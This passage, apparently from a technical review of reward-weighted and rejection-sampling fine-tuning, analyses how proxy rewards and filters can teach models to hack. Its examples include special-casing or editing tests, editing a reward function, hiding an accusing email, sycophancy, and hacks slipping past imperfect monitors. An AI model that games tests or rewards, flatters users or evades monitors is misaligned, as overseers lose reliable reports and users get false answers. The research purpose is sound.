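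Neither the weight nor the measurement depends on how the model reached its answer. Suppose that on a four-option question, 40 percent of attempts use sound reasoning and always succeed, while the rest use faulty reasoning and succeed a quarter of the time. Then 55 percent of attempts pass, and 27 percent of those contain faulty reasoning. Fitting the filtered distribution exactly still raises the share of sound reasoning from 40 to 73 percent. So even when many of the filtered examples contain faulty reasoning, training on them isn't necessarily harmful.

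The exact update multiplies the odds of sound against faulty reasoning by the ratio of their pass rates, which is 4 in this example. If faulty reasoning reached the right answer only once in 100 attempts, as it might when the answer is a large number, the share of sound reasoning would rise to 98.5 percent. Filtering can do harm when a shortcut passes more often than careful work. Suppose a careful derivation succeeds 80 percent of the time because of slips, and a pattern-matching shortcut succeeds 90 percent of the time on the training problems. The filter then lowers the share of careful derivations from 40 to 37 percent, while measured accuracy rises slightly, from 86.0 to 86.3 percent. If the shortcut failed on users' problems, the developer would find out only from a test containing such problems.

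### Checker errors over several rounds

The checker can also misjudge the answer itself. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 35 percent of the time, and the checker rejects 10 percent of the right answers and accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones. One exact update raises accuracy to 83 percent. With more wrong answers getting through, the gain shrinks:

| Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after one exact update |
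|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 percent | 83 percent |
| 30 percent | 62 percent |
| 50 percent | 49 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |

Accuracy falls only if the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Random errors in the checker therefore slow the improvement but don't reverse it.

Whether a second round helps depends on whether the checker's errors are random or systematic. If they were random each time, a second round with 10 percent errors would raise accuracy from 83 to 98 percent. But a program that compares strings, like any fixed filter, normally gives the same result for the same answer, so a second round would leave the 17 percent of wrong answers in place. A different checker, or people judging a sample of the accepted answers, could find those errors.

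Mukherjee and colleagues, Qin and Springenberg, and the filtering experiment in *On the Generalization of SFT* each used one fixed dataset. Their gains therefore come from the stage when the covariance between proxy and true reward is most likely to be positive, and they don't show how long it stays positive. Le Roux and colleagues trained for several rounds, but they tested the model with the same kind of answer check they used in training, so their results can't reveal a shortcut that satisfies both.

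### Effects outside the trained task

Developers usually want a model to keep its other abilities, which a reward for mathematics doesn't measure. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports large losses in these abilities after plain fine-tuning on demonstrations, where every example has a weight of 1. Training Qwen2.5-7B-VL-Instruct, a model that handles text and images, on text-only mathematics raised its score on AIME 2025 from 1.9 to 10.2 percent but lowered its score on MMLU, the 57-subject test, from 63.1 to 45.4. Another model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.3 to 22.1 percent, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, fell from 73.9 to 54.4.

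The proposed method limits how far each token's probability can move from a recent snapshot of the model. With this limit, the first model scored 10.7 on AIME 2025 and 62.4 on MMLU, and the second scored 22.5 on AIME 2024 and 72.1 on IFEval. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable without lowering mathematics scores. The limit applied most often to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long written reasoning. The damage might also be smaller when a model trains on its own outputs, since these are closer to what it already writes.

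Tightening the bound doesn't reliably prevent such losses. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several methods on three models and uses TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, as one of its benchmarks outside the trained domain:

| Method | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0 | 67.0 | 59.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.7 | 59.5 | 49.4 |
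| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 49.6 | 60.5 | 50.3 |
| DFT | 60.8 | 65.1 | 57.3 |

Importance weighting left all three models below their starting scores. It was 6 points worse than plain fine-tuning on the first model and about 1 point better on the other two. DFT preserved more of the original score each time, but it did poorly on medical and factual questions, so neither reweighting method is safer in general. Mukherjee and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it had trained on, so their results would not show a loss on other datasets.

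## When selected examples teach unintended behaviour

The lower bound and the covariance identity treat each answer as a separate item. In the exact update, making one answer more likely affects only the other answers to the same prompt, which lose probability when the update renormalises. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on one answer also changes its answers to other prompts, including those with no scored answers.

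For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of an answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\eta\sum_i w_i\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x'),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the parameter changes that make the training answer $y_i$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely. If a network produces flattery in much the same way on every topic, rewarding it on one topic will increase it on others. No theorem about the reward constrains these inner products, so only experiments can show how large they are. An answer with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum, so including it in training doesn't directly make that answer or similar ones more or less likely.

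### Exploits that spread to new tasks

An early test of this spread, from 2024, used expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The experimenters wrote eight datasets of simple tasks in which a bad answer earns the highest score, and trained the model on four of them. In those four, the model scores by agreeing with the user's opinion, endorsing the user's factual mistake, telling a person what that person wrongly believes, or picking whichever answer a grader has said will get the most points. The four held-out datasets involve more serious behaviour. In them, the model scores by taking an unethical action that wins approval, taking one that earns reward, choosing code that only special-cases the tests, or hiding an email that accuses the model of misconduct.

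Training ran for 15 rounds. In each round, the model answered 100 prompts from each training dataset five times, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. This selection is strong, because a bad answer that the model gives 10 percent of the time appears at least once in five samples 41 percent of the time. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the training included this reasoning even though the scorer didn't see it.

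After training, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the held-out datasets, on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the code task. The model's reasoning also mentioned more often how it would be evaluated and what the user believed, according to GPT-4 Turbo's labels of samples from before and after training.

Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards, so comparing one model before and after training can't show how much of the increase came from rewarding bad answers. In other, better-controlled experiments from the same project, the experimenters gave GPT-3.5 Turbo examples written by another model, either as training data or in the prompt. Examples of hacking led to 1.3 to 2.0 times as much hacking on held-out datasets as the better of two baselines, honest examples and no examples. Honest examples also increased hacking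 in most settings, so the 2.6-fold rise probably overstates the effect of the reward.

The control closest to rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the model's own answers to the opinion questions. One copy trained on 500 answers that agreed with the user, and another trained on 500 unfiltered answers. The copy trained on answers that agreed with the user earned more proxy reward than the other on every dataset except the code and email tasks, which resemble the opinion questions least, so the flattery spread only to more similar tasks. It also did worse than the other copy on versions of the tasks in which the honest answer scores highest.

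These experiments made hacking unusually easy to learn. At least half of the training prompts had an exploitable reward, and the exploit usually meant choosing one of two options. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 dataset of exploits on harmless tasks by Taylor and colleagues, also makes hacking unusually easy to learn, and they found that training on it led to misaligned behaviour. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, object that most demonstrations in *School of Reward Hacks* are deliberate hacks, which may not reflect how misalignment arises in ordinary training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained on low-stakes exploits typically find new hacks in new environments and, in some cases, misbehave more broadly.

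Reward hacking can spread in both directions between quite different exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit one kind of reward and tested it on others. Training on code exploits raised the rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of code exploits from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. The model's purpose in this setup was to find exploits, so hacking may spread much less in ordinary training.

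### Exploits that sampling doesn't find

Expert iteration can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it at least once. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, trained GPT-4o-mini on a sequence of tasks in which only misbehaviour earns a high reward. The first rewards agreeing with the user about philosophy, and the second rewards overpraising bad poetry. In the next two, the model has to report that a checklist is complete when it isn't. The final task, used only for testing, lets the model edit its own reward function. For each training task, they sampled from the latest model, kept the attempts that scored above a threshold, and fine-tuned on them.

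With ordinary sampling, the model never edited its reward function. This is weak evidence of safety, because two of the three runs stopped after the second task when they had too few successful attempts to train on. The researchers then gave the model up to five attempts per task, showing it its reward and letting it reflect between attempts, while keeping the total number of generated tokens the same. Even when tested with only one attempt, the model trained this way edited its reward function in two of the three runs, though very rarely.

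Reflection helped the model find rare exploits, which the filter could then select for training. On one checklist task, GPT-4o-mini without further training never cheated in 10,000 single attempts but did so in 2 percent of sequences with reflection. Limited exploration therefore prevents some hacks as well as some improvements, and better exploration allows both. McKee-Reid and colleagues used one model and small datasets, and they caution against drawing conclusions about production training.

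### A few hacks that pass the filter

In most real datasets, only a small share of the selected answers will be hacks. Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of such a share. In their task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file that contains the test. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly.

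OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2 percent) were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on the kept attempts and then trained them further with GRPO on the proxy reward.

Immediately after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever hacked, so a developer testing them then would have seen nothing wrong. Most of them began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in more than 96 percent of attempts, but it did not learn to hack when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated both stages, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried.

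The result varied between models, and Llama3.1-8B never learned the exploit. In another test with three smaller models, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of them with hacks. Hacking started later with 5 percent, and in two of the three models it also levelled off at a lower rate.

The hacking also spread, in a different form, to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The researchers showed the models up to three test cases per problem and counted programs that hard-coded the visible answers. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after both stages. Another language model classified the programs, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

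The training examples came from a different model, so this wasn't reward-weighted fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. But the filter has the same weakness in both cases, and the overall figure of 1.2 percent understates it. The researchers noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so hacks are likely to be concentrated on hard problems. If 1 percent of attempts on one such problem are correct, 3 percent edit the test, and the rest fail, one exact update on that problem leaves a policy that edits the test 75 percent of the time, even when hacks are a tiny fraction of the whole dataset.

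### Honest solutions with reasoning about hacks

A filter that removes every hack would seem to solve this problem, but an experiment from August 2025 found that honest solutions can also teach hacking. It used coding problems whose prompts include the test cases, one of which is wrong. A program can therefore pass all the tests only by treating the faulty one as a special case, which the experimenters counted as a hack. They proceeded as follows:

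1. Sample reasoning and solutions from GPT-4o-mini with an added instruction to pass the tests even if this requires special-casing. Under this instruction, the model hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. Draw up to ten samples per problem in order to find an honest one, and discard all remaining hacks. This left 146 samples, all with honest solutions.
3. Fine-tune on these samples with the instruction removed from the prompts.

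The experimenters then tested the model on new problems of the same type, and it hacked significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same samples made the model hack less often.

They also used GPT-4o-mini's samples to train other OpenAI models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. Every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Since the effect appeared in models that hadn't produced the samples, it can't come entirely from hidden statistical traits that pass only between copies of the same model.

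As with the reasoning that STaR rewrites, the lower bound doesn't cover this procedure, because the samples come from one prompt and the training uses another. Write $x'$ for the prompt with the instruction and $x$ for the prompt without it. The training objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')}\big[w\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x')}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,w\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

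The filter sets $w$ to 0 for hacks and 1 for honest solutions, but an output's effective weight also depends on the ratio that multiplies $w$. That ratio is largest for outputs that the instruction makes much more common, such as those that dwell on passing the tests. The procedure therefore rewards thinking about how to pass the tests, even though the labels are correct.

An output consists of reasoning $z$ followed by a solution $a$, and its weighted log-likelihood splits into two parts:

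$$w\log\pi(z,a\mid x)=w\log\pi(z\mid x)+w\log\pi(a\mid x,z)$$

The checker evaluated only $a$, but the same weight multiplies both terms. The first term makes reasoning about the tests more common, and the second makes the model more likely to end such reasoning honestly. The hacking rate depends on which effect generalises better.

Some invented numbers show how the overall hacking rate can rise or fall. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests on 10 percent of problems, and hacks on 40 percent of those problems and 2 percent of the others, for an overall rate of 5.8 percent. Now suppose training raises the share of test-focused reasoning to 50 percent and lowers the two hacking rates to 25 and 1 percent. The overall rate rises to 13 percent, although the model hacks less often after each type of reasoning. If the share had stayed at 10 percent, the overall rate would have fallen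 to 3.4 percent.

A second model might start by reasoning about the tests on 90 percent of problems and hacking on 60 percent of those, for an overall hacking rate of 54 percent. If training lowers the share of problems with test-focused reasoning to 50 percent, and the hacking rate to 40 percent with that reasoning and 1 percent without it, the overall rate falls to about 21 percent. This would explain why hacking rose in models that started low and fell in those that started high. A policy that fitted the training data exactly would never hack on the training problems, so the increase depends on how the network generalises.

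### Objections to the experiment

Readers raised several objections to the result in public discussion. One asked how much of the reasoning in the 146 samples was suspicious, since the result would be unsurprising if nearly all of it was. The experimenters drew ten samples at random and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They then used a language model to label the reasoning in the dataset. Half of the samples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. In one sample, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, then wrote the correct function.

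These figures make the result less mysterious and support the explanation that the reasoning is responsible. They don't prove it, because the experimenters hadn't trained a model on the solutions alone, without the reasoning. The experimenters agreed that this would be an informative test. If hacking still rose, something in the honest code itself would have to be responsible.

Another objection was that the filter might have missed some hacks, because it relied on a language model as judge. The experimenters replied that they had read many of the samples and searched for words such as "incorrect". They found two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed, and removed them. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed. Khalifa and colleagues' results also weaken this objection somewhat.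 In their models, a dataset with 1.2 percent hacks produced almost no hacking until reinforcement learning began, whereas in this experiment hacking increased straight after fine-tuning.

A reader also suggested that filtering might remove the problems where hacking is most natural, leaving samples that discuss hacking mainly where it was impractical. Drawing ten samples per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem with a high hacking rate usually yields one honest solution.

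The most successful objection was to the experimenters' finding that training on honest samples with the instruction removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. The ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. In a fairer comparison, with the instruction removed in both cases, training on hacks produced the most hacking of all. Filtering therefore did help, but not enough to bring GPT-4o-mini back to its starting rate.

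The experimenters tested only this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they are almost certain that this mechanism does not explain hacking by current frontier models. Developers could still create similar conditions by accident, because sampling with a special prompt and training without it is a known way to make a model behave as if the prompt were always present. For example, telling the model to try hard to pass the tests might seem like a harmless way to get more usable samples.

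### Changing the training prompt instead

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with two of the same researchers, did the reverse. It kept the hacks in the training data and added an instruction requesting them, then tested the model without the instruction. If the prompt already asks for a hack, the model can learn to produce it without becoming as inclined to hack in general.

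In one experiment, researchers trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that hard-code the answer to a visible test. With two of their four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. The researchers think the model still learned correct syntax and how to follow the task format. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

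In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposes the correct solution. In each example, the model praises the user, confirms the solution and works through the problem. These examples contained no false statements, but the trained model also confirmed wrong solutions. The training data didn't distinguish between confirming correct solutions and confirming every solution. Stating in the training prompt that the user was correct usually reduced this problem, although changing one word from "behave" to "respond" made one instruction much less effective.

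*Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to act as a malicious assistant. Earlier work had found that using this kind of instruction during training reduces misbehaviour in standard tests. The trained model still misbehaved under several other instructions, including a benign one. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts may therefore overestimate how much the training instruction helps.

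### Giving flagged samples zero weight

The obvious way to handle suspected hacks in reward-weighted fine-tuning is to set their weight to zero. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, tested the GRPO equivalent, called screening, which drops every flagged sample before calculating the update. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the trained model hacked on about 79 percent of test problems.

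They first used a perfect monitor, which flagged exactly the samples that passed only because they replaced the test function. Screening greatly reduced hacking, to 0.9 percent, but it still rose slowly in some runs, even though no hack ever contributed to an update. The monitor didn't flag programs that replaced the test function and also solved the problem. Those programs earned full reward, and attempts to replace the function became more common during training. In terms of the inner products above, a correct program that replaces the test function is similar to an incorrect one that does so, so training on the first makes the second more likely.

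Subtracting a penalty from the reward of flagged samples worked slightly better, with hacking at about zero, because it pushes the model away from hacks and similar behaviour. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, a penalty can reduce a weight only to zero, because a negative weight would invalidate the lower bound. A developer who wants to keep the bound could have the monitor flag every attempt to replace the test function, but this would also discard some correct programs.

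Screening was less reliable with imperfect monitors. When the monitor was a language model, its accuracy during training was only about 50 percent, and the trained model learned to hack in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20 percent in four runs with screening and in one run with a penalty.

One cause was that the monitor also discarded many honest samples, which gave the hacks it missed more influence. The same happens when a weighted update renormalises. Suppose 80 percent of the passing samples are hacks, and the monitor catches 90 percent of them. If it keeps all the honest samples, hacks make up 29 percent of what remains. If it discards half of the honest samples, hacks make up 44 percent. A developer therefore needs to inspect the samples that a monitor lets through, as well as measure the share of hacks it catches.

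## What developers have reported from production models

Several developers have described using rejection-sampling fine-tuning in their production models, and some have described failures caused by a proxy reward. These reports are weaker evidence than the experiments. Developers rarely train a second model that differs in only one stage, so a change in behaviour could come from the reward, new data or a later stage of training. They also choose what to publish, so they may never report failures that nobody outside the company noticed.

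The published pipelines also differ from the procedure that the lower bound covers. Some developers sample from their latest model but fine-tune an earlier checkpoint, often one that has only been pre-trained. The exact update stays the same because it depends only on the samples and their weights. But the guarantee compares the new policy with the sampling policy, and an earlier checkpoint usually starts with a lower surrogate than the sampling policy. Raising the surrogate therefore guarantees an improvement over the sampling policy only if it ends above the sampling policy's surrogate.

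### Reward scores and human ratings for Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes repeated selection in unusual detail, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, V1 to V5. In each round, it sampled several answers per prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model, kept the answer a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. Meta used only this method up to V4, then added PPO. It trained the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers, so they were imitating a stronger model.

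The developers trained the reward models on more than a million human comparisons. On new pairs of answers, the helpfulness model gave the higher score to the answer annotators preferred 63 percent of the time. This rose to 81 percent when annotators thought one answer was significantly better and fell to 55 percent when they saw almost no difference. Pairs of nearly equal quality contribute little to the covariance between score and quality, so this pattern makes a positive covariance more likely.

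Meta also asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward scores were well calibrated with the ratings overall. However, overall calibration doesn't show that ratings rise with the score among answers to the same prompt, the condition that would make one exact update safe.

As a further check, Meta scored its models with a second reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. It suggested that frequent updates might be the reason. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using answers from its latest models, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the answers change. This explanation is plausible because each update depends on the covariance over the current policy's answers. But Meta didn't report a run with the reward model held fixed, so we can't tell how much the new labels helped.

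The size of the improvement depended on the judge. By V3, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2's answers above ChatGPT's on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's advantage was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60 percent of the time. On about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36 percent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5 percent, with ties in the rest. The human ratings used different prompts and a model that had also gone through PPO, so the smaller advantage among human raters isn't evidence of overoptimization. But Meta used the reward scores to choose between candidate models in each round, and only later confirmed major versions with human ratings.

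V3, which was trained only on samples from V2, struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. Meta noticed this by reading outputs, and responded by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. It reports considerable improvement but gives no figures.

Meta describes the regression as forgetting, in which a network loses an ability that its new training data doesn't exercise. The reward model might also have undervalued rhyme, which would make the covariance negative on poetry prompts. Adding old samples could help in either case, and Meta didn't publish the reward scores for poems, so its report isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

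### What changed in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of a similar procedure. Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, and a reward model chose the best. After fine-tuning on these answers and other data, Meta used DPO instead of PPO because DPO needed less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta collected new human preferences in each round.

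"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that in early rounds, the selected data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, which Meta reduced with hand-written rules. Meta also scored the quality of its samples with the reward model and by prompting Llama 3 to grade them, and the two scores often disagreed. Meta kept samples that either method rated highly because this found the most good samples in an internal test. However, this rule also keeps bad samples that only one method overrates.

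The clearest test of whether selection matters came from programming, where Meta found that training its 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated code didn't help and could make it worse. Smaller models did improve when they trained on a larger model's code. If the 405B model's samples were unfiltered, the covariance identity explains why it didn't improve. Unfiltered samples all have equal weight, and equal weights have zero covariance with quality, so the exact update would leave the model unchanged. Any actual change would come from fitting errors.

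Meta then introduced information about which programs worked:

1. Llama 3 wrote a solution to a programming problem, and automatic tools checked it for errors such as bad syntax.
2. Llama 3 also wrote unit tests, and Meta ran the solution against them.
3. If anything failed, Llama 3 saw the error messages and tried again. About 20 percent of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.
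4. Meta fine-tuned only on dialogues that ended with every check passed.

This produced about a million dialogues. The paper presents execution feedback as the remedy for the earlier problem but doesn't isolate the filter's contribution. The tests were also an imperfect proxy. Meta acknowledges that passing them didn't guarantee correctness, and after a failure the model could change the tests to fit its code instead of fixing the code.

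A stricter filter initially lowered Llama 3's benchmark performance. For answers that mixed code with ordinary text, Meta had earlier versions of the model give one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only answers with both points. Performance fell mainly because the filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. As in Štrupl and colleagues' analysis, the prompts on which the model did worst had the least influence on the fit.

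This could happen even if the judge ranked the answers to each prompt correctly. Meta recovered the performance by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which kept those prompts in the data.

### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek calculated the reward with fixed rules that checked mathematical answers against a key, programs against test cases, and the format of the output. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the pipeline.

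R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output often mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It then fine-tuned the model again, using rejection sampling, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

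For the rejection-sampling stage, DeepSeek drew several answers per prompt from the model that had finished the first round of reinforcement learning, and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the whole collection. The published scores before and after this stage are mixed:

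| Benchmark | Before rejection-sampling stage | After it | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, model judge) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examination questions) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
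| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

On AIME, the retrained model scored higher than the model that had produced its samples, as we would expect if the filter improved the samples' accuracy and the retrained model fit them well. But this stage also added examples of writing and software engineering, to which DeepSeek attributes the gains on AlpacaEval and Aider. Without a model trained on unfiltered samples for comparison, we don't know how much the filter contributed.

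DeepSeek was more willing to use a model as a judge in this stage than in reinforcement learning on reasoning. For some problems, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each answer with a reference answer. A reference makes judging easier, and a policy has less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes in one round of filtering than over thousands of training steps.

DeepSeek did use neural reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of reinforcement learning, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on these preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Its supplement shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell.

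This is a clear gap between a reward and a desired ability, but it doesn't establish a negative covariance on the prompts the reward model scored. A helpfulness reward isn't meant to measure success in programming contests. Training on general prompts may have damaged programming ability through the network's shared parameters, even if it improved the general answers.

The large final gain on AlpacaEval also needs careful interpretation, because both the reward and the benchmark relied on language models' judgements. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the 66,000 preference pairs used for the helpfulness reward. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, provided more independent evidence. R1 shared first place there in January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

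Rule-based rewards don't prevent reward hacking either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an outside test of models that use tools, found substantially more hacking in R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. Both started from the same pre-trained model, but only DeepSeek-V3 had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### User feedback and GPT-4o

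On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how it used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

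Before release, the model's scores on OpenAI's evaluation datasets were generally fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and it then scores well in a trial that counts the same ratings. The testers' judgements were less precise but more independent of those ratings.

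The covariance condition may explain how a useful signal could have this effect. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings may be positively correlated with quality on most prompts, but they could be negatively correlated when a user wants approval for a bad plan. When a developer adds two rewards, their covariances with the true objective also add, so a large enough weight on the ratings can make the total negative on those prompts. OpenAI hasn't published the scores or weights needed to check whether this happened.

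OpenAI made these changes in reinforcement learning, so the episode is evidence about user ratings as a proxy but only indirect evidence about weighted fine-tuning.

The laboratory study *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence that selection can increase sycophancy. It tested models with different kinds of misbehaviour. One experiment fine-tuned models on the answers that a public reward model scored highest, and sycophancy systematically increased. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by an average of 6.2 percentage points, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

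### Disclosures in 2026

A limited search found no 2026 system card or technical report that both describes rejection-sampling or reward-weighted fine-tuning of a production model and reports a measured gap between training reward and intended behaviour. The search may have missed some reports, and developers may have measured such gaps without publishing them.

The closest disclosure is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, which explained in April 2026 why its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, with instructions to use language playfully. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning and found that one reward signal scored answers with these words higher than otherwise similar answers.

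The habit also appeared outside the Nerdy personality. According to a summary in The Deep Feed (2026), that personality accounted for 2.5 percent of GPT-5.4 traffic but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore mentioned at nearly 80 times the rate in other traffic, which still produced a third of the mentions.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the habit, the model then produced it more often, and some of its outputs were used for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

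Without selection, supervised training on a model's own outputs shouldn't make a habit more common. The habit can grow if the selection favours it, or if the samples come from a model or prompt that produces it more often. Reusing an older model's outputs can therefore pass a rewarded habit to a new model even after the developer has removed the reward. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward signal, but it hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

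*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world. Its developers used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. They sampled four answers per question, filtered them for correctness and other qualities, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on about a million examples. The correctness filter used the same reward as the preceding reinforcement learning, so any wrong answers that the model had learned to give because they were rewarded could also pass the filter.

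*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, comes closer to reporting a gap. Answers grew longer during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes, without a matching gain in usefulness. Its developers put reinforcement learning with a neural reward model last, to limit how long the policy could exploit that reward. They also monitored the reward model's scores on prompts from a separate benchmark. This can show whether higher scores carry over to new prompts, but it would miss answers that the reward model overrates on those prompts too.

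*CacheRL* (2026), a research project on agents that call software tools, measured a side effect of selecting training examples by score. GPT-5 graded 1,527 example solutions for answer quality, and the researchers kept the 673 that scored at least three out of five. Training on these alone reduced the rate of tool calls from 83 to 52 percent. The selected examples averaged 1.5 calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data, partly because an earlier filter had removed examples with more than five calls. Training on both datasets together restored varied tool use and kept the improvement in answer quality.
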